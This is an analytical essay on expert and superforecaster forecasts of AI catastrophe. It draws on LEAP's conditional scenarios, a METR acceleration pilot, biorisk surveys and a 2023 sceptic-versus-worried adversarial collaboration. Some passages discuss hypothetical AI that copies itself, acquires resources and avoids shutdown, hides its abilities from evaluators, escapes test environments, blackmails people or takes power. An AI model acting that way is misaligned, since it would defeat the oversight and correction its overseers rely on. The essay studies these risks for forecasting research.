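The slow scenario still includes some AI progress. The Institute describes it as a plateau close to 2025 levels, while *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it nearly AGI. The scenario also ends in 2030, 70 years before the last deadline in the catastrophe question, so AI progress could still speed up in between.

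### Five times the risk

The catastrophe question used the slow and rapid scenarios. These are the median expert's answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported them. The ratio and difference are calculated from those answers.

| AI-related catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
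| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

The ratio is highest for 2030, as one would expect, since very capable AI does not exist by then in the slow scenario. But the ratio is still five for 2100, and it is hard to attribute all of that to whether the AI arrives. Even if rapid progress made arrival by 2100 certain, slow progress up to 2030 would have to cut the chance of arrival to 20% to produce a fivefold gap. In the previous wave, the median expert put the overall chance of AGI by 2100 at 80%. If slow progress lowered it to 60%, arrival would explain a factor of about 1.7. The remaining factor of three would have to come from early arrival being more dangerous, or from the extra years of exposure before 2100.

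The forecasters' written reasons support the first of these. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. This is close to McAleese's argument for delay. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected that smaller disasters would first frighten governments into imposing protections.

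The extra years seem to matter too. In the rapid scenario, half of the risk by 2100 falls after 2050, at least two decades after AI has caught up with the best humans. Unlike McAleese, who treats superintelligence as a step risk, the LEAP experts apparently expect a danger that lasts, at roughly 0.2 percentage points a year up to 2050 and 0.1 after that. (The scenario falls short of superintelligence in his sense, so they may also be allowing for a later transition.)

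The panel also forecast catastrophes from any cause. The median expert puts that risk at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with 10% for AI-related catastrophes. The Institute divided each respondent's AI risk by their total risk, and the median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

These shares give no sign that experts expect rapid AI progress to make other dangers, such as pandemics or nuclear war, much less likely. In the rapid scenario, the total risk is 15% and AI accounts for 10%, which leaves about 5% for everything else. In the slow scenario, if the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, then the total is about 7%, which again leaves about 5%. These sums are rough because they mix medians.

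Forecasters may differ in the share of risk they attribute to AI partly because they label the same catastrophes differently. Those who attributed most of the risk to AI wrote that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. If terrorists used a chatbot to help design a virus, one forecaster might count the resulting pandemic as an AI catastrophe and another as a biological one, even if they agreed about how likely it was.

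Assuming rapid progress also raised forecasts of lesser harms. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Experts put the chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 at roughly 25% if progress is rapid. Without assuming rapid progress, they expected little change in the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies.

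The panel also associated fast progress with good outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in the next wave, the panel's forecasts for rapid progress included more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate and a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

### Why the difference is not a causal effect

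A conditional probability describes the worlds in which its condition holds, and those worlds may differ from the rest in many ways besides the pace of AI. The figures in the table therefore don't mean that the experts expected slowing AI down to reduce the risk by 2100 from 10% to 2%.

Suppose the great powers are equally likely to cooperate or not. If they cooperate, rapid progress has a 10% chance and the risk of catastrophe is 1%. If they don't, rapid progress has a 90% chance and the risk is 11%. In this example the pace of AI has no effect on the risk, because only cooperation matters. But most rapid worlds are worlds without cooperation, so

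risk if rapid = 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%

risk if slow = 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%.

These are exactly the LEAP medians. A forecaster with these beliefs would give the same answers as someone who thinks speed itself is deadly, and would see no benefit in slowing AI unless the slowdown also brought cooperation.

The bias can run the other way. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If governments slow AI down because they have found it dangerous, some of the most alarming scenarios will be ones with slow progress, and the gap in forecast risk between slow and fast scenarios will understate the harm that faster progress causes.

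For 2026, the median expert expected cybercrime losses of $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, although the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. AI capabilities in 2030 cannot cause crimes in 2026, but rapid progress by 2030 is evidence that AI was already improving quickly in 2026, and the experts seem to have reasoned this way. The same applies to the twelvefold gap in the risk of catastrophe by 2030.

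A survey can ask respondents how much of a difference is due to AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put the same three scenarios to economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters. In the rapid scenario, respondents expected the share of American adults in work or looking for it to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed only about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. LEAP's summary of the catastrophe forecasts contains no similar breakdown, so we can't tell from it how much of the eight-point gap the experts would attribute to speed.

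### Moving belief from slow to rapid

Even without a causal reading, the conditional forecasts show how a change of mind about progress should affect a person's forecast of risk. If she moves some probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one and leaves everything else alone, then

change in risk = probability moved × (risk if rapid − risk if slow).

With the LEAP medians for 2100, moving 20 percentage points of probability from the scenario with a 2% risk to the one with a 10% risk adds 0.2 × (10% − 2%) = 1.6 percentage points to the overall risk. The same move adds 0.8 points to the risk by 2050 and 0.18 points to the risk by 2030.

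Imagine that Priya gives slow progress a 30% chance, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 20%. (LEAP's experts averaged 28% for slow and 23% for rapid in 2025, though critics dispute whether those figures are probabilities.) She accepts the medians of 2% and 10% and guesses 5% for the moderate scenario. Her overall risk by 2100 is

0.3 × 2% + 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.1%.

After the move she gives slow progress 10% and rapid progress 40%. Most people would call that a large change of mind about AI, and it raises her overall risk by nearly a third, to 6.7%. Her guess at the risk under moderate progress doesn't affect the size of the rise in percentage points, because the probability of that scenario stayed the same.

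A surprising test result need not move Priya's estimate by as much as 20 points. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in LEAP's eighth wave expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. If a model reached that horizon in 2027, Priya would have good reason to think that software was on course for the rapid scenario. But that scenario also includes prize-winning novels and robots that can repair a sink in an unfamiliar home, and a software test is weak evidence about what robots will be able to do.

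The 1.6-point figure would also be wrong for many panel members, because medians do not strictly combine this way. The table shows three invented forecasters whose medians match LEAP's.

| | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Ratio | Added by moving 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 1% | 10% | 10 | 1.8 points |
| Rosa | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 0.2 points |
| Sami | 10% | 12% | 1.2 | 0.4 points |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.4 points |

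The median forecaster here sees risk rise by only half, and the median change is 0.4 points, whereas comparing the median risks of 2% and 10% gives a fivefold increase and an extra 1.6 points. The 2% is Rosa's forecast and the 10% is Quinn's, so the difference between them isn't any one forecaster's view. Means don't have this problem as long as everyone moves the same amount of probability. One solution that keeps the median is to calculate each person's ratio first, as the Institute did for AI's share of total risk.

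### Agreement about acceleration, disagreement about its effects

Two groups that disagree about risk may disagree about how AI will progress or about what effects that progress would have. Asking both groups to assume the same progress helps separate the two disagreements. If their risk forecasts then converge, they were mainly disagreeing about progress.

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot study with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. The experts had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI, and METR warns that they do not represent AI experts in general. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, perhaps because AI had taken over much of AI research.

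The study measured progress in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computing power. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need half as much to get the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by the same factor in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If it had grown fourfold a year in that period, it would grow 64-fold (4³) a year after the acceleration.

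The experts' median probability for this was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI would do better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5.

METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. But nearly all of the shift in forecasts came from the superforecasters. The experts' median hardly changed, perhaps because many of them already expected AI to have this ability. News that a person expects cannot change her forecasts much. If she gives a test result a 95% chance and an acceleration a 20% chance, the result can raise her forecast of an acceleration to at most 20% / 0.95, or about 21%. For the same reason, neither group thought that a superhuman score on RE-Bench, which has day-long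 research tasks, would be very informative, since many already expected AI to have mastered it by 2027.

The forecasts also depended on which assumption was chosen. When the groups assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

Experts and superforecasters in the pilot then estimated the probability of four extreme events, including global energy consumption halving or doubling within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration did not close the gap.

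Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions under these assumptions. If an expert's forecast doubles from 18% to 36% and a superforecaster's doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%, the gap between them grows from about 18 percentage points to 35. Like Ana and Ben, the two groups disagreed much more about the baseline risk than about how much AI progress would multiply it.

Their written reasons suggest two explanations. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, whereas the superforecasters were split on this, so the two groups were sometimes imagining different scenarios. The superforecasters also doubted that AGI would transform energy use or cause a disaster like COVID, because they expected technical and physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent either. Describing the acceleration more precisely might resolve the first disagreement but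 would not resolve the second.

The medians could easily have come out differently, because there were only 18 participants and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude. The events are also an imperfect stand-in for catastrophe, since energy consumption could double because of an economic boom. But the much larger economic survey suggests the same conclusion. When Karger and colleagues split the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy by source, different views of what highly capable AI would do accounted for more of it than different views of how fast AI will progress. They present this as evidence against the view, which they attribute to Cunningham (2025), that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about the pace of AI progress.

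### A virology test that AI passed early

LEAP's scenarios won't be resolved until the end of 2030, but one condition in the Institute's study of biological risk had already been met when the study was published in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what large language models could do. One assumption was that a model tested in early 2026 would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

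The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year, and at 1.5% if a model passed the test. The superforecasters' answers were similar. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect a model to pass the test until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached the virologists' level in April 2025.

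This error about capability implies a correction to the forecast of risk. Suppose Tara gave a 5% chance that a model would pass by early 2026, with an epidemic risk of 1.5% if it did and 0.24% if it didn't. Her overall forecast was

0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24% = 0.3%.

Once she learns that a model has passed, only the first case remains, so her forecast should be 1.5%. It rises fivefold because she was wrong about AI, even though she has learned nothing new about viruses or terrorists.

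Tara could reasonably disagree with some of this. If a model passed five years early, the test may have been easier than she thought, or a poorer measure of the skill that makes an epidemic possible, in which case her 1.5% was too high from the start. She might also expect governments and AI companies to respond. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also stopped people from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

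The 1.25% figure is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact numbers. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a live virus sounds far more dangerous than doing well on a test about laboratory problems, yet the median risk for it is slightly lower. The experts may have treated each ability as a sign that AI was becoming dangerous in general, without distinguishing much between the abilities.

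A later survey suggests that the correction did not spread very far. After o3's result was public, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. An outbreak could qualify either by killing 100,000 people or by causing $1 trillion in damage, and the damage criterion should, if anything, make it more likely. Their median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts had given before they knew that a model had passed. These were different people, so the survey can't show that anyone failed to revise. Still, if experts in general had believed the 1.5% forecast and heard about o3, the median would probably have been higher.

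That survey was mainly meant to forecast the results of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with the internet alone and others with language models as well. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with language models to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

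This time people had overestimated AI, so they should lower their estimates of the risk. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues describe the trial as a relevant signal of the risk, which is the right way to read a conditional forecast here. Novices' failure in a supervised laboratory is evidence about what untrained people elsewhere could do with the same models, though it does not itself make the world safer.

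The forecasters also considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. When told to assume that 25% of novices with language models succeeded and 5% of those without, they gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7%. Before the original trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with language models to succeed, yet the median risk was 0.3%. The cases differ, because forecasters then also expected more than 5% of the internet-only group to succeed. Still, it seems people may give a higher risk when a survey tells them to assume a capability than when they expect it themselves, possibly because the assumption draws their attention to it. If so, LEAP's fivefold difference could overstate how closely its members connect progress with danger in their everyday forecasts. The Institute could test this by showing each forecaster only the slow or only the rapid scenario and checking whether the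 gap is smaller.

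## What sceptical and worried forecasters disagree about

The experts and superforecasters in METR's pilot still disagreed about the danger when they all assumed the same acceleration in AI. Two years earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had run an adversarial collaboration to find the source of such disagreements. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to understand each other's case and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

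In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe eight weeks of debate in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

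Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The two camps argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other camp. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried camp's fell from 25% to 20%.

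The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, and the group's average fell slightly while its median rose.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two camps still disagreed. At the end, participants wrote down the three best arguments on each side, and each camp mostly described its opponents' arguments as the opponents had. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one exception. The worried participants listed the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics left it out when they described the worried view.

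Critics of the 2022 tournament complained that it lacked people who could make the case for AI risk well. For this study, staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded it, recommended or approved the worried experts. This addressed the complaint but made the sample less typical. The organisers chose 22 people because they disagreed, so the study can show what divides the two groups but not how common either view is.

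### How to measure a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger question. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each, and all but one of these would resolve by 2030. Participants estimated the chance of each event and the risk of existential catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then calculated the risk if it didn't happen.

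An event makes a poor crux if it would change someone's mind but almost certainly won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore use a measure called *value of information*, which is the improvement a forecaster expects in her logarithmic score from learning the answer. If her estimate of the risk moves from p to q, the information gained is

K(p → q) = q × log₁₀(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₁₀((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

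If the event has a chance c of happening, then

value of information = c × K(p → risk if it happens) + (1 − c) × K(p → risk if it doesn't).

A question's value can also be expressed as a share of the maximum possible value, which is that of learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

A second measure, *value of discrimination*, indicates whether the answer would bring two people closer together. If their risk estimates are a and b, their disagreement is K(a → b) + K(b → a), and

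value of discrimination = disagreement now − expected disagreement after the answer.

A negative value means the two people should expect to end up further apart. Since they may also disagree about c, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds.

For example, Yael and Blake (pseudonyms used in the study), a worried participant and a sceptic, considered whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

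| | Yael | Blake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this finding | 31.5% | 15% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| Risk if an evaluator reports the finding | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Risk if none does | 19.4% | 0.196% |

For Yael, K is 0.0066 if the finding comes and 0.0016 if it doesn't, so the value of information is

0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016 = 0.0032.

Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.234 to her, so this question provides about 1.4% of the maximum. The question is worth about 4,000 times less to Blake, whose estimate would hardly change whatever the answer.

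Their disagreement is 0.493 now. It would be 0.696 after the finding and 0.401 without it. Their combined odds give the finding a 22.2% chance, so the expected disagreement is

0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.466,

which is about 5% less than now. In percentage points, the gap of 22.7 would shrink by about one on average. (The study says 1.2, because it takes 5.35% off the gap instead of averaging the two possible gaps.)

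### Which events would change people's minds

Of the questions the participants found that resolve by 2030, the one about self-copying AI would do most to reduce disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. But for Yael and Blake, the median pair, it closes only about 5% of the gap. Most of that reduction comes from the possibility that no finding of self-copying AI appears by 2030, which would reassure the worried participants a little.

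The median sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance, though it would raise her estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent forecaster who starts at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to events that would raise her estimate to 1%, because 10% × 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

The table shows this question with five others. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not combine exactly.

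| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried, sceptics | Worried camp's risk: if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk: if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65%, 70% | 25%, 16% | 0.12%, 0.12% |
| US economy grows by 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
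| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

The two camps expected similar progress in programming, and the median sceptic didn't think that progress mattered for the risk. The sceptics expected more progress in mathematics than the worried camp did. They gave a 20% chance, against the worried camp's 10%, that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic's value of information for that question was zero, so she could consistently remain a sceptic even if AI solved one of these problems.

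The median member of each camp gave economic growth of 4% no weight as evidence about AI risk. Some participants pointed out that the American economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s, and many saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk.

Capabilities that look dangerous in themselves made better cruxes. One of the stronger ones was whether the computing power needed for the best performance on a major AI benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month. Both camps tended to see such a fall as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself.

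These weak links between single milestones and risk are compatible with LEAP's fivefold gap between slow and rapid progress, because a programming milestone is only one small sign of the rapid scenario. The two studies also asked different people about different outcomes.

The only question with a later deadline was about explosive growth, defined as world output exceeding its previous peak by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070. The worried camp's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and their ranges didn't overlap. Across all 22 participants, forecasts of explosive growth and of catastrophe correlated at 0.72, far more strongly than AGI dates and risk did among the safety leaders. But the organisers had recruited from both ends of the debate and left out the middle, which would inflate the correlation for any question that separates the camps.

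Participants also disagreed about how explosive growth would relate to the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would go with a higher risk, eight with a lower risk, and four saw no connection. Some took explosive growth as a sign that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, others as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. Despite this disagreement, forecasts of the two events were strongly correlated across participants. Among the four invented forecasters, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, the two forecasts were uncorrelated even though each of them linked progress to risk.

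### Whose change of mind counts

For each camp, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics cared most about future superforecasters, and the worried participants about the five alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano. The median sceptic would learn nothing from those researchers. Gus, a sceptic, explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

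The question about alignment researchers would probably increase disagreement between the camps. Both camps thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates. If the researchers don't, the worried participants will become more worried and most sceptics won't change their forecasts. For the median pair, expected disagreement rises by about 10%.

Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants were treating a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, so this need not be tribal loyalty. If people whose reasoning a participant trusts become worried by 2030, they have probably seen something that would worry the participant too. The participant would learn much less from the same change in people whose reasoning they think is poor.

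The worried participants also disagreed among themselves about the self-copying question. Some thought the finding would mean dangerous AI was arriving early. Ume would lower the risk estimate from 60% to 3%, reasoning that an AI that openly showed testers such abilities would most likely be aligned, since a hostile one clever enough to succeed would hide them.

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, and an event can be relevant to one of them without settling it. For example, if AI agents escaped from a test environment, that would be some evidence that they could evade control. But the self-copying question resolves as "yes" only if evaluators conclude, based on real conditions or a close simulation, that leading models have all three abilities. Christiano's warnings in September 2026 don't suggest that his estimate of the risk has halved, but three of the other four researchers could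 still settle the question about halved estimates.

The ranking of the cruxes is less reliable than the formulas make it look. Participants forecast one event, a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI, in both a ten-minute and an hour-long version. The worried camp's median estimate of the risk if the event happened was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the hour-long one, so the same event went from raising their estimate of the risk to lowering it. The organisers also resampled their 11 sceptics to test how much the ranking depended on who took part, and found that the order of most of the sceptics' lower-ranked questions was mainly noise.

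### Questions drawn from interviews

The participants may have missed better cruxes. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for them by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would help reduce the world's population below 5,000 before 2100. They then named events that would change this estimate substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had happened. Each interview produced a branching diagram, the conditional tree of the title.

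The researchers turned these events into 75 questions that could resolve clearly. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk. The researchers then compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

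| Question | Average share of maximum value |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many citizens' ordinary powers | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers try to shut down an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
| Best question from the forecasting sites: success in aligning superintelligence | 0.28% |

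The second question would resolve as "yes" if, for example, AI systems stopped at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. It was also among the most informative questions for the experts. Both groups found questions about concrete harm very informative, but the experts put more weight than the superforecasters on whether researchers had aligned advanced AI. The 2023 debate had produced a similar split, with worried participants watching alignment research and sceptics watching for lethal technologies and power-seeking AI.

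Deep-learning revenue ranked high, which is a reason not to dismiss economic evidence altogether. Large revenues from deep learning show that people are paying for it, whereas an economy can grow by 4% a year without AI. The weak results for economic questions in 2023 may be partly due to the choice of indicator.

Questions from forecasting sites are more often about the pace of AI, and less often about its dangers, than questions from the interviews. When McCaslin and colleagues sorted the questions by topic, 48% of those from the sites concerned acceleration and 7% concerned harm, compared with 36% and 20% of those from the interviews. Someone who follows the popular questions on these sites may therefore learn a good deal about AI progress but little that would change her mind about catastrophe.

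However, the rankings come from only eight people, who were relatively sceptical and made some of their forecasts very quickly. A high value of information means that an answer would change these forecasters' beliefs, but not necessarily make those beliefs more accurate. All the experts were highly concerned about existential risk, so the study doesn't show whether they differed from the superforecasters because of their training or because of their views on risk.

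### Where the two camps part

Both camps in the 2023 debate expected AI to become very capable this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The camps therefore nearly agreed about P(A) in the formula P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A). Dividing each camp's final risk estimate by its P(A) gives a rough P(C | A), the chance of catastrophe if AI becomes that capable, of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried camp.

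The sceptical and worried forecasters disagreed about how soon they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median forecast was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

The sceptics argued that the last few per cent of tasks could matter a lot and take a long time, as they have with self-driving cars. They thought machines would need physical skills to control resources, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, perhaps because it cost too much or because governments agreed to hold it back. The worried participants gave this a 4% chance. They replied that AI could act through computer systems and through people it paid or blackmailed, and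 that human-level AI would speed up the research needed for further advances.

The two camps were furthest apart on the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100. The worried camp's median was 12% and the sceptics' was about 0.02%, a ratio of 800 before rounding. For extinction caused by humans deliberately using AI as a weapon, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 18. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about whether AI would develop goals that led it to kill people.

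Sceptics argued that few of the countless goals an AI might have require human extinction. They said an AI might be indifferent to people, or pick up human values from the human data used to train it. Worried participants relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that even an indifferent AI would acquire resources and avoid being switched off. It could then destroy people's means of survival while pursuing something else. The sceptics accepted that this could happen but wanted evidence that it was likely.

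Even a hostile AI might find it hard to kill everyone, since some people live in very remote places. To see how much this possibility affected the forecasts, the organisers asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the worried camp. The ratio between these medians is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, so the possibility of survivors explains part of the sceptics' low numbers, but a large disagreement remains.

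Finally, the sceptics had more faith in society's response. They expected early accidents to provoke strong countermeasures, while the worried forecasters expected commercial and political rivalry to make developers careless. The sceptics still took the risk seriously, and one argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Agreement over a thousand years

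The sceptical and worried forecasters gave much closer estimates when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the world's population or reduce well-being in the median country to below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10.

| Period | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
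| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The last row comes from a separate estimate that none of these outcomes would occur, which is why the sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30%. The worried camp thought nearly all the danger would come this century, while the sceptics thought most of it would come later. A forecast that stops at 2100 therefore makes the two camps look more opposed about AI's eventual effects than they are.

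Although their totals are similar, the two camps may fear different outcomes. In the forecasts for this century, extinction accounted for most of the probability that the worried camp gave to bad outcomes, while the sceptics were mainly concerned about low well-being, especially if people used AI for oppression.

The narrower definition, existential catastrophe, leaves out an outcome that many people who fear AI would want to include, in which AI takes power permanently but leaves billions of people alive in a booming economy. One worried participant lowered a forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that humanity survives, at least for a while. The drop is largely due to how catastrophe is defined, though in the results it looks like growing optimism.

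The organisers had considered a broader definition but struggled to write one that a panel could apply. Their worried advisers also thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The questions about mass death and low well-being partly make up for the narrower definition. None of the questions would cover a takeover that left people alive and fairly contented, although the forecasts for AI displacing humans suggest that the camps disagree about its timing too.

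### Arguments with many steps

The camps also had a more basic disagreement about which outcome needs a special explanation. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried participants compared the arrival of superhuman AI to the arrival of humans, who wiped out large mammals on most continents.

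The sceptics thought catastrophe depended on a long chain of events, while the worried forecasters thought survival did. Suppose catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance once the previous ones have happened. The risk is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the risk is about 67%. Even quite optimistic estimates for each step can't close this gap if two people disagree about whether the chain leads to survival or disaster. When the sceptics summarised the worried view, they left out its argument that survival depends on many things going right.

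The study also found that worried participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics preferred precedents and demonstrations. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to calling this a difference in worldview, arguing that if the worried participants trust such arguments only when the subject is AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

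Another reader thought the difference came from the positions themselves. A sceptic can point out that nobody has ever built a technology able to kill everyone. Someone who expects the future to break with the past has to explain why, which takes more steps whatever kind of argument she prefers.

A commenter replying in the same discussion accepted this explanation but denied that it helped the worried camp. The commenter argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably no exception. The commenter added that people who work on AI safety have a motive to believe in the danger, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

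The 2022 tournament found no link between short-range accuracy and views of long-run risk, which weakens the point about forecasting records. The superforecasters had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, so their doubts still count as considered opinion. The worries of the other camp do too, and several of its members also had strong public records on short-range questions. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying whether the same people trust long theoretical arguments in other debates, and whether people who trust such arguments forecast more accurately.

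## How forecasts are revised and errors corrected

Someone who forecasts next year's AI test scores finds out next year whether her forecast was too low or too high. For forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100, even the outcome may provide little evidence about who was right.

In the 2023 debate between sceptical and worried forecasters, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried participant put it at 20%. Suppose an onlooker thinks the two forecasts equally likely to be the right one. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the odds in favour of the sceptic's forecast go up by a factor of

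(1 − 0.0012) / (1 − 0.20) = 1.25.

Her confidence in the sceptic's forecast rises from 50% to about 56%. A catastrophe would shift the odds against that forecast by a factor of 167, but would leave hardly anyone able to revise their beliefs.

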